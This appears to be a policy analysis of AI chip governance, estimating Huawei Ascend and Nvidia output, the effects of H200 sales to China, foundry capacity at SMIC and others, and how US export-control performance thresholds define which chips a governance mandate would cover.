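Buyers in other countries can often choose between Nvidia and Huawei, so their purchases should be a better test of the critics' argument. Huawei has been looking for such buyers since at least 2025, when it offered its older 910B in the Gulf and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. It was not ready to export the newer 910C, so it offered remote access to a system in China instead. More recently it has pursued government projects in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The Egyptian news site El Balad, citing Bloomberg, described Egypt's trial of Ascend chips in August 2026.

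| Customer | What Huawei offered or discussed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 910Bs, in the low thousands | No interest (July 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | 910Bs, in the low thousands | Talks "advanced", according to one source (July 2025) |
| Thailand | 910Bs, in the low thousands | Unclear (July 2025) |
| Malaysia, private project | About 3,000 Ascends | Huawei said it had shipped none (2025) |
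| Malaysia, government | 910Cs for a $494 million project | Under serious evaluation (September 2026) |
| Egypt, government | A data centre | Testing Ascends; Washington preparing a rival bid (August and September 2026) |

None of these reports confirms an order or a delivery. The closest to a claim of exports comes from Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, who said in September 2026 that the company supplies limited volumes to countries with particularly strong demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He did not name the countries.

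Malaysia is the most important case because it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. The project would still be small. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on 910Cs at an assumed $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000 chips, or 15,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia wants more control over national data, which fits the critics' account of a wary buyer, but the reports do not mention fear of tracking or back doors. One person familiar with the government's thinking said officials regarded the decision as purely commercial.

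### Why lost sales may not mean more uncertified chips

Xu also said that Huawei could not make enough accelerators for China, so it had no plans for a full international launch. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components.

The shortage weakens the critics' case considerably. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each Ascend sold to Malaysia is one fewer for Chinese companies. So the number of uncertified accelerators in the world stays the same, and the largest uncovered cluster in China might shrink slightly. Nvidia would probably sell the chips Malaysia rejected to someone else. The critics' prediction becomes more plausible in later years, if Huawei's factories catch up with demand and its foreign customers have already learned its software.

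A tracking feature could also help American companies sell to more places. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, had shipped it legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with export permits and an agreement against resale. After Washington imposed new licence requirements on the region in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Honest buyers in those countries lost deliveries because of suspected smuggling.

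*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* notes that some lawmakers are reluctant to allow wider chip sales because of diversion. They might be less reluctant if they could see where the chips were. GeoComply, a geolocation company that backs tracking, called better location checks a straightforward win for industry and security, though it could expect to gain business from them. Malaysia's trade minister has also asked for more oversight, urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers so that officials could monitor how they use the chips, although Malaysians can more easily accept monitoring by their own government than by Washington.

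Nvidia has also become less consistent about whether customers will tolerate tracking. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, and that it offered the software as an option while opposing a legal requirement. Nvidia now plans to make foreign neoclouds use such software, so presumably it does not expect to lose many of them. If many did switch to Huawei and cited the software, the critics would have the direct evidence they now lack.

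### The 2026 rule on H200 sales

The US government has tried to win Chinese buyers back. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. BIS implemented the policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

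An exporter selling to China must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The rule does not require a governance feature, but a later mandate could use the same laboratories to check for one.

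Defenders of H200 sales to China expect the chip to displace Chinese ones. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for their Chinese rivals' chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told a podcast in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

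Critics expect the H200s to add to what China already has. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that the rule's cap would allow about 1 million H200s, and that these would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with using only Chinese chips. Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, argued that total computing power matters more than each chip's efficiency, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

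McGuire's figures imply that Chinese plants would supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s in 2026. Even if a million H200s displaced all of those chips, China would still install two and a half times as much computing power that year as the displaced chips would have provided. The critics therefore have the better argument about China's total computing power, at least at first.

The defenders could still be right about uncertified chips in the longer run. Suppose Chinese output starts at 400,000 H200-equivalents a year and would double annually without competition. Chinese plants would then make 2.8 million over three years. If a million imported H200s arrived in the first year and slowed that growth to 50%, the plants would make only 1.9 million. China would have 2.9 million in total, slightly more than without the imports, but about a third fewer would be made in China. This would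 improve coverage only if the H200s carried a governance feature and Beijing let them in. After the H20 dispute, the feature would give Beijing another reason to refuse.

### What happened to the H200s

China has not yet taken enough H200s to test either view. From December 2025 to May 2026 American officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies sought to sell there, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes data that still listed several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, the South China Morning Post reported.

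Deliveries then increased. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and unnamed sources said around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's sales figure cannot include all of those chips, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 would be an implausible $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales, or the sources overestimated the stockpile.

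Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s is some evidence for displacement. A government that expected the chips only to add to its computing power would have less reason to keep them out, unless it feared dependence or wanted to bargain. Even before BIS published the rule, David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). But any H200 sales that Beijing blocks cannot displace sales of other chips.

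Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile, if Beijing allowed it, could settle much of the dispute. If H200s displace Ascends, Huawei should lose orders, have to reverse its price rise and give SMIC less work. If they only add to China's supply, Huawei should keep selling everything it can make at about the same price. Orders and prices would respond before production, since an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, according to JP Morgan's estimate.

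McGuire expects Chinese companies to build data centres abroad with Chinese chips, which they would need less at home if they imported H200s. In that case, the imports would shift uncertified accelerators to other countries without reducing their number. To tell whether the number falls, researchers would have to count all the Ascends Huawei makes, not just those it sells in China.

The test would also fail if Beijing released the chips only where Huawei had none to sell. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. Under that policy, Huawei's sales would hold up even if its customers preferred Nvidia's chips.

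## How much computing power comes from uncertified plants

Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed public count of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, but they are much faster, so they are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the extreme of Epoch's uncertainty range.

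Epoch divides the 2026 total among three products. The last column is the number of units multiplied by each chip's rated speed. It adds up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Logic dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Two of about 400 mm², from SMIC | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | The same two dies | 160,000 |
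| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Two of about 665 mm², many from TSMC | 330,000 |

Epoch's estimate and the press reports that seem to confirm it are not fully independent. Epoch took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a Tom's Hardware report about Huawei's plans, and estimated the numbers of the other two products from the memory available for them. Its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both articles may be based on Huawei's own targets. If Huawei shipped only half of the 950PRs it planned, its output would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents lower than Epoch estimated.

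Converting Ascends to H100 equivalents also overstates their performance. On paper, a 910C is 76% as fast as an H100, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, while DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60%. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But better software can speed up chips that customers already own, so a regulator would be wise to plan around the 76% figure.

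### Why other estimates differ

The estimates for 2025 are close to each other. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends, up from 507,000 in 2024, and 653,000 of the 2025 total were 910Cs. They considered a widely reported figure of 200,000 far too low.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 looks very different from Epoch's. In September 2025 they expected Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs the following year. Epoch has a similar figure of 240,000 for accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but it also counts 1.26 million others. Most of these are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work with slower memory, and 910Cs that use foreign memory from Huawei's stockpile. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

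ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's production of chips that matter for AI at roughly a million, including 300,000 to 600,000 910Cs. Epoch's figure of 430,000 is near the middle of that range.

The lowest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to the Hudson Institute, IFP expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of American output. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, or 3.4 times that of an H100, so the range is roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's figure for American output converts to about 23 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Epoch's figure for Nvidia, so the two estimates differ mostly on Huawei. Without the 950PR, Epoch's total would fall to about 500,000, which is within IFP's range, but that may be a coincidence.

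The Council on Foreign Relations also overstates Nvidia's lead over Huawei when it claims that Huawei would still make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. A hundred times Epoch's 2026 figure for Huawei would be 88 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch does not expect Nvidia to approach 100 million a year until 2028.

### Other Chinese designers and plants

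Besides Huawei, Epoch lists Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as Chinese accelerator designers that are expanding production, and smaller companies such as Hygon also sell accelerators. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces. If that is right, the others will add about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and bring the Chinese total to 1.1 million. The 80% is only an input to Epoch's model of memory supply, so the figure for the other companies is much less reliable than Huawei's.

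Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Huawei could still have produced less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia sells most of its accelerators outside China and each is much faster than Huawei's.

Most of the logic dies come from SMIC. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* described plans for SMIC to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, and for Chinese chipmakers together to triple their output of AI chips. A second foundry, Hua Hong, may now be making 7-nanometre chips too. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites Reuters as saying that Huawei was involved, and calls it plausible that Hua Hong adopted SMIC's process. TrendForce describes central and local governments pressing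 the leading chipmakers to expand.

Huawei also has its own plants. Patel and colleagues reported that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and that its plants could produce more than SMIC by 2026. They wrote that all high-volume production was still at SMIC in September 2025. If Huawei's plants take over production of the Ascends, SMIC will have more capacity for Cambricon, whose accelerators ByteDance already favours. An agreement that certified only SMIC would then miss much of China's output.

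### From wafers to accelerators

SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. ASML does not ship China the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest patterns, so SMIC relies on older deep-ultraviolet machines and processes some layers several times. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and inferred that SMIC prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart, then doubles their number twice to get transistor fins 32 nanometres apart. N+3 packs logic about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect.

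To get from wafers to finished accelerators, the calculation is:

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Suppose SMIC uses 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, a sixth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast as its advanced capacity in 2026. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on each wafer. For the die yield, Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch assumes a packaging yield of 80%. The result is:

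10,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.26 × 0.80 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.75 million accelerators

At about half an H100 each, these chips would provide the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. This matches Epoch's total only by coincidence, because Epoch's total includes 910Cs.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others fixed. The ranges are rough guesses at what could happen over the next few years.

| Term | Value used | Range | Accelerators a year |
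|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 10,000 | 5,000–30,000 | 0.9–5.2 million |
| Die yield | 26% | 15–50% | 1.0–3.4 million |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 60–95% | 1.3–2.1 million |
| Dies per wafer | 140 | 80–140 | 1.0–1.75 million |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 2–4 | 0.9–1.75 million |

The number of wafers matters most. It is also the easiest factor to change, because Beijing could tell SMIC to make more Ascends and fewer phone processors. Patel and colleagues note that Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy phone chips from TSMC, so Chinese phone makers would not all depend on SMIC. Putting four dies in each accelerator would reduce the number of accelerators, but each would be about twice as fast, so total computing power would hardly change.

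The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's estimate need only about 6,100 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's forecast capacity. SMIC could make far more logic dies than Huawei can use, because memory is the tighter limit.

Yield depends heavily on die size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%. Extending the example gives yields of about 35% for each die in an Ascend 950 and 18% for each die in an Ascend 910C. A wafer would then provide enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only 7 Ascend 910Cs. Smaller dies would therefore more than double the computing power Huawei gets from a wafer, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C on paper.

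In *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, TechInsights doubts that N+3 will be viable for data-centre chips because dies much larger than a phone chip will have low yields. The smaller dies partly address this problem, and Epoch says the 950PR was already in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights also expects that China might continue out of national pride even if the chips failed commercially. Unprofitable chips would add as much to the uncovered stock as profitable ones.

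### Coverage without China

Coverage today is zero, because no accelerator carries a mandated feature. If every Nvidia accelerator made in 2026 had the feature and no Chinese one did, 23 million of 24.1 million H100-equivalents, or 95%, would have it. This is an estimate of the most a mandate could achieve without China, though including other American designers would raise it slightly. Broadcom, for example, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's accelerators in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

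Adding Patel and colleagues' counts for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch's for 2026 gives about 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, or about 2 million including chips from other Chinese designers. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress forecasts that China will have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including capacity rented abroad, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. The remaining 3.1 million or so would be broadly consistent with the 2 million total if Chinese plants added another million in 2027.

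Smuggling is a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good guide to the present size of the largest uncovered cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. Xataka reports that Epoch believes it contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.

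Epoch estimated the site's power by counting and measuring cooling units in satellite images, since all the heat from the chips has to leave the building. It checked that estimate against the size of the substation and the number of backup generators. It then used estimates of Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation to work out which chips were probably inside. Horinger offers some evidence of how much Huawei has installed, but it does not independently confirm how many Ascends Huawei makes, because Epoch needed the sales estimates to get from power to chips.

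The 113,000 accelerators at Horinger equal about 14% of Huawei's 2025 output. If the rest use as much power per chip, 800,000 Ascends would need about 1.2 gigawatts, or seven sites the size of Horinger. Searching for those sites would be a useful test of the production estimates.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site is in Ulanqab and could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. At half an H100 each, the chips would be worth about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger today. They are also half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the schedule depends on how quickly Huawei can produce more.

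| Site | H100-equivalents | When |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | August 2026 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 104,000 | End of 2026 (estimate) |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 151,000 | December 2027 (planned) |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 81,000 | Late 2027 or later (planned) |
| Huawei, Horinger | 141,000 | Early 2028 (estimate) |

DeepSeek intends to use its chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plans to train models on them. But it could later decide to, and without a governance feature on the chips, outsiders would have no signed usage reports showing the change.

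The sites in the table are close in size to O'Gara and colleagues' example of 100,000 H100s, but the largest data centres have grown since 2025. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so even Wuhu will probably be further behind the largest site when it is finished than Horinger is now.

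But Beijing could build a much larger cluster than any of these. If it sent all of Huawei's 2026 output to one project, it would have 880,000 H100-equivalents, about three quarters of Colossus 2's computing power. At Horinger's power use per chip, the project would need about 2.3 gigawatts. Linking so many chips would be difficult, and taking them from every Chinese AI company would be very costly. A government that believed it was in a race might still build the cluster, so treaty negotiators should probably worry more about these 880,000 H100-equivalents than about the 81,000.

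### What would widen or narrow the gap

Epoch expects the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to widen at first. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This forecast leaves out accelerators with slower memory, like the 950PR, which a mandate would also fail to cover. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch calls this estimate rough, and it depends on Chinese memory production growing 18-fold in four years. If that happened, Huawei could supply a cluster as large as today's Colossus 2 about every month.

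The computing power of new AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues and Chinese output doubles every year, uncovered production will quadruple by 2028, to 4.4 million H100-equivalents, but the best possible coverage of new chips will still rise from 95% to 97%.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are the main way for other countries to slow Chinese production. Epoch expects the restrictions on lithography machines to keep SMIC at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines before then. Heffernan notes that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a less advanced machine in 2023, but that it has never gone into use.

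The restrictions have large gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML could still sell China its NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7-nanometre chips, even to some SMIC plants. When Washington announces new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often match them six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. Switzerland has no equivalent controls, so Swiss companies such as VAT Group can also keep supplying vacuum components to Chinese toolmakers. One of those toolmakers is SiCarrier, which Huawei created to copy foreign machines and which has raised $2.8 billion.

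The proposed MATCH Act is meant to close these gaps. It would press allied governments to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing, and would extend American rules to foreign suppliers if their governments refused. A ban on servicing could have the quickest effect on existing plants, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts. Chinese engineers would probably keep many machines running, but with more breakdowns and lower yields.

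Even so, the Act might do little to reduce Ascend production at first. If SMIC needs only a tenth of its advanced capacity for the 950, it could lose half its advanced capacity and still make every die Huawei can use, as long as it made fewer phone chips. Higher yields at SMIC would make little difference for the same reason. Logic equipment will matter more once China has enough memory, and SMIC might then make fewer Ascends in 2030 because of machines it could not buy in 2027. Patel and colleagues therefore want controls on the equipment for making high-bandwidth memory as well.

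### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

A mandate would also need to cover every advanced foundry outside China. CNAS (2026) quotes a Broadcom executive as saying that TSMC is reaching the limits of its production capacity, which gives designers a reason to take orders to Samsung or Intel. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Even a small plant at this level could matter more than SMIC. Suppose Rapidus used 5,000 wafers a month for dies the size of an H100's, with 60 on each wafer, a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 95%. It would supply about 2 million accelerators a year, each probably faster than an H100, and so more than twice the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all depend on American and allied equipment and are based in the US or allied countries, so getting them to join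 should be much easier than getting SMIC to. But if a mandate bound only TSMC, customers could avoid the governance feature by ordering from one of these three companies, without going to China.

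## Which chips count as covered

A foundry that joins a mandate still needs to know which of its customers' chips must carry the governance feature. Phones, cars and cameras now contain processors that do AI arithmetic, and nobody proposes putting licences and tamper-proof enclosures on all of them. A regulator therefore has to define covered chips in a way that includes accelerators such as the H100 and excludes processors such as those in doorbell cameras.

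The coverage figure also depends on where the threshold is set. For accelerators made in 2026, a mandate without China could reach about 95% coverage at best. If the regulator then raised the threshold so that Huawei's Ascend 950s no longer counted, coverage would rise to nearly 98%, even though the chips themselves were the same.

### Performance or intended use

A regulator can cover every chip above a certain speed, or only chips meant for particular uses or buyers. Aarne and Petrie call the first approach comprehensive deployment and the second targeted deployment. Speed is fairly easy to check with a datasheet or a test, but the fastest gaming cards are also fast enough to count as accelerators.

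A test based on a chip's intended use can exempt gaming chips, but it relies on how the seller describes the chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act, would have exempted chips "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". A company could market fast chips for workstations, and its customers could still fill a data centre with them.

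Foundries would find a use test especially hard to apply. Nvidia puts the same logic die in its RTX 5090 gaming card and in cards it sells for servers, so TSMC cannot tell from the die which product it will go into. A mandate on the logic die therefore practically has to define coverage by performance.

### The American thresholds

American export rules mostly go by performance, with an allowance for use. They put advanced AI chips in a category called 3A090, whose full text BIS republished in February 2025. The main measure is total processing performance:

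TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS ignores the higher speeds that makers often advertise for data containing many zeros.

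The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. BIS counts only dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that foundries use on 16- or 14-nanometre and newer processes. Computing done on an older die still adds to the TPP, but the die's area does not count, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large die from an old process. A chip made entirely on an old process has no countable area to divide by, so the only test that clearly applies is the TPP threshold of 4,800.

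| Tier | A chip is covered if it has |
|---|---|
| Upper | A TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 |
| Lower | A TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, however dense it is.

The next table applies both measures to four chips, using their makers' advertised speeds and approximate die areas.

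| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,370 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 838 | 6,700 | 750 mm² | 8.9 | Over 4,800, with easier export terms |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 8,000 | 800 mm² | 10 | Upper tier |

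The H20 misses the lower tier by about 1% on TPP and 9% on density. Nvidia did this by using the same large die as the H100 and disabling much of it. The disabled part still counts as die area, which keeps the density down. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a die half the size, the density would have been 5.8 and the H20 would have needed a licence.

### How the line moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first version of the line in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it both reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the speed measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, and the H800 still did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100.

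A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original conditions with the present thresholds. BIS had learned that some chips the first rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. It seems to have set the new thresholds with the A100 in mind, because that chip's TPP of about 4,990 and density of about 6.0 are just over both upper-tier limits.

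BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Without it, buyers could legally have used four data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,000 each in place of one H100. Under the revised rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 falls outside the rule only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon. Four such chips would need over 12 times as much silicon as the H100 they replaced.

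BIS amended the category again in April 2026 but left the thresholds unchanged.

### Did smuggling replace legal avoidance?

Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that the 2023 revision appeared to have covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling had replaced legal avoidance. They cite this as evidence that workable thresholds are possible, but they do not propose using the same ones in a treaty.

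They were right about smuggling, given Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The revision ended legal sales of the H800. Its replacement, the H20, has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP).

But legal avoidance continued. In the same month that Aarne and Petrie published, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China because of the speed of the chip's memory and connections. The 3A090 thresholds for processors don't measure either speed. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and orders it could no longer fill.

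The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have learned from this. When it eased sales of the H200 in January 2026, it set a limit on memory speed as well as a TPP limit of 21,000. McGuire says the new rule allows chips 13 times as powerful as before, which is the ratio of 21,000 to 1,600. The new TPP limit is about nine times the H20's TPP.

Nvidia also made gaming cards to fit the exemption. The RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, versions for the Chinese market, have TPPs of about 4,710 and 4,750. Other Chinese companies avoided the threshold by renting covered chips in foreign data centres. BIS was already worried about such rentals in 2023 but did not restrict them until November 2026.

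Aarne and Petrie's claim therefore holds for chips suited to large training runs, but not for AI chips in general. A governance mandate might cause less avoidance than these export rules did. Designers who kept a chip just under the export threshold could sell it throughout China. Staying just under a mandate's threshold would save perhaps 5% of the chip's cost and reassure buyers who fear remote shutdown. Most designers would probably not slow their chips for that, but a government that wanted unmonitored computing power might well pay for slower chips.

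### Inference chips, programmable chips and central processors

Some companies make chips only for inference. Groq's first such chip, for example, does 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. The American thresholds have no exception for inference chips. Adding one could weaken even a treaty that aimed only to limit training. These chips often lack the memory or software to train a model, but developers now do a growing part of training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its successes, and inference chips can run the attempts. An exemption would also leave out chips that could run a stolen or dangerous model for many users at once.

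Programmable chips are harder to measure because the customer decides what the circuitry does after buying it. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that such a chip has no inherent ability to calculate, and asked for a practical manual. BIS considered writing one but simplified the formula instead. The current text includes programmable chips and requires measuring them by their highest theoretically possible speed, but it treats the highest speed the maker advertises as that maximum. For these chips, the two could differ widely. A regulator could instead test them with the fastest AI design anyone has published for them.

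Central processors, the general-purpose chips that run servers, have also started to pass the TPP threshold of 4,800. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P has a matrix unit in every core, and each unit can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. This gives the chip a TPP of about 4,200 at its base speed of 2 gigahertz and just over 4,800 at 2.3 gigahertz. BIS does not name central processors among its examples of covered chips, but it does not exclude them.

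Few people would choose Xeons for a large training run, because their memory is slow and they cost too much for the AI work they do. A mandate could reasonably exempt processors whose memory is below a certain speed. Without an exemption like this, a fixed threshold would gradually cover most of the world's servers.

BIS also excludes some products because of what they are for. In 2023 it told companies that it does not classify routers, network-security boxes or DNA sequencers as computers, even if their chips are fast enough to qualify. A manufacturing mandate could avoid disputes over a product's purpose by requiring the feature in every covered chip, whatever product the chip goes into.

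### Dies, packages and boards

A designer can divide an accelerator into small dies that each fall below the coverage threshold. The density test partly prevents this, because cutting a die in half halves both its TPP and its area, leaving its density unchanged. Each of the two dies in an Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 4,000 and a density of about 10, so each would be covered on its own.

But the density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. If Huawei divided the same computing power among six dies of about 133 square millimetres, each would have a TPP of about 1,330 and fall below that threshold. Smaller dies also have better yields, so a regulator who measured each die separately would encourage a design SMIC already has reason to prefer.

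BIS avoids this by adding up all the processing units and logic dies in a package. Its due-diligence rule for foundries counts transistors in the finished package for much the same reason.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export category for computers with AI chips depends on the performance of each individual chip. One covered chip makes the whole computer covered, and BIS refused to exempt computers that contain only one because exporters could use them to get around the rule. But a board full of chips that each fall below the performance threshold stays outside the category. Another category does add up performance across chips, but it measures the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, which matters little for AI.

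The table shows how a designer could arrange eight dies, each with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 150 square millimetres, and whether the upper-tier limits would cover each arrangement under each way of measuring.

| Arrangement | Per die | Per package | Per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in one package | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Two in each package, four packages on a board | Missed | Caught | Caught |
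| One in each package, eight packages on a board | Missed | Missed | Caught |
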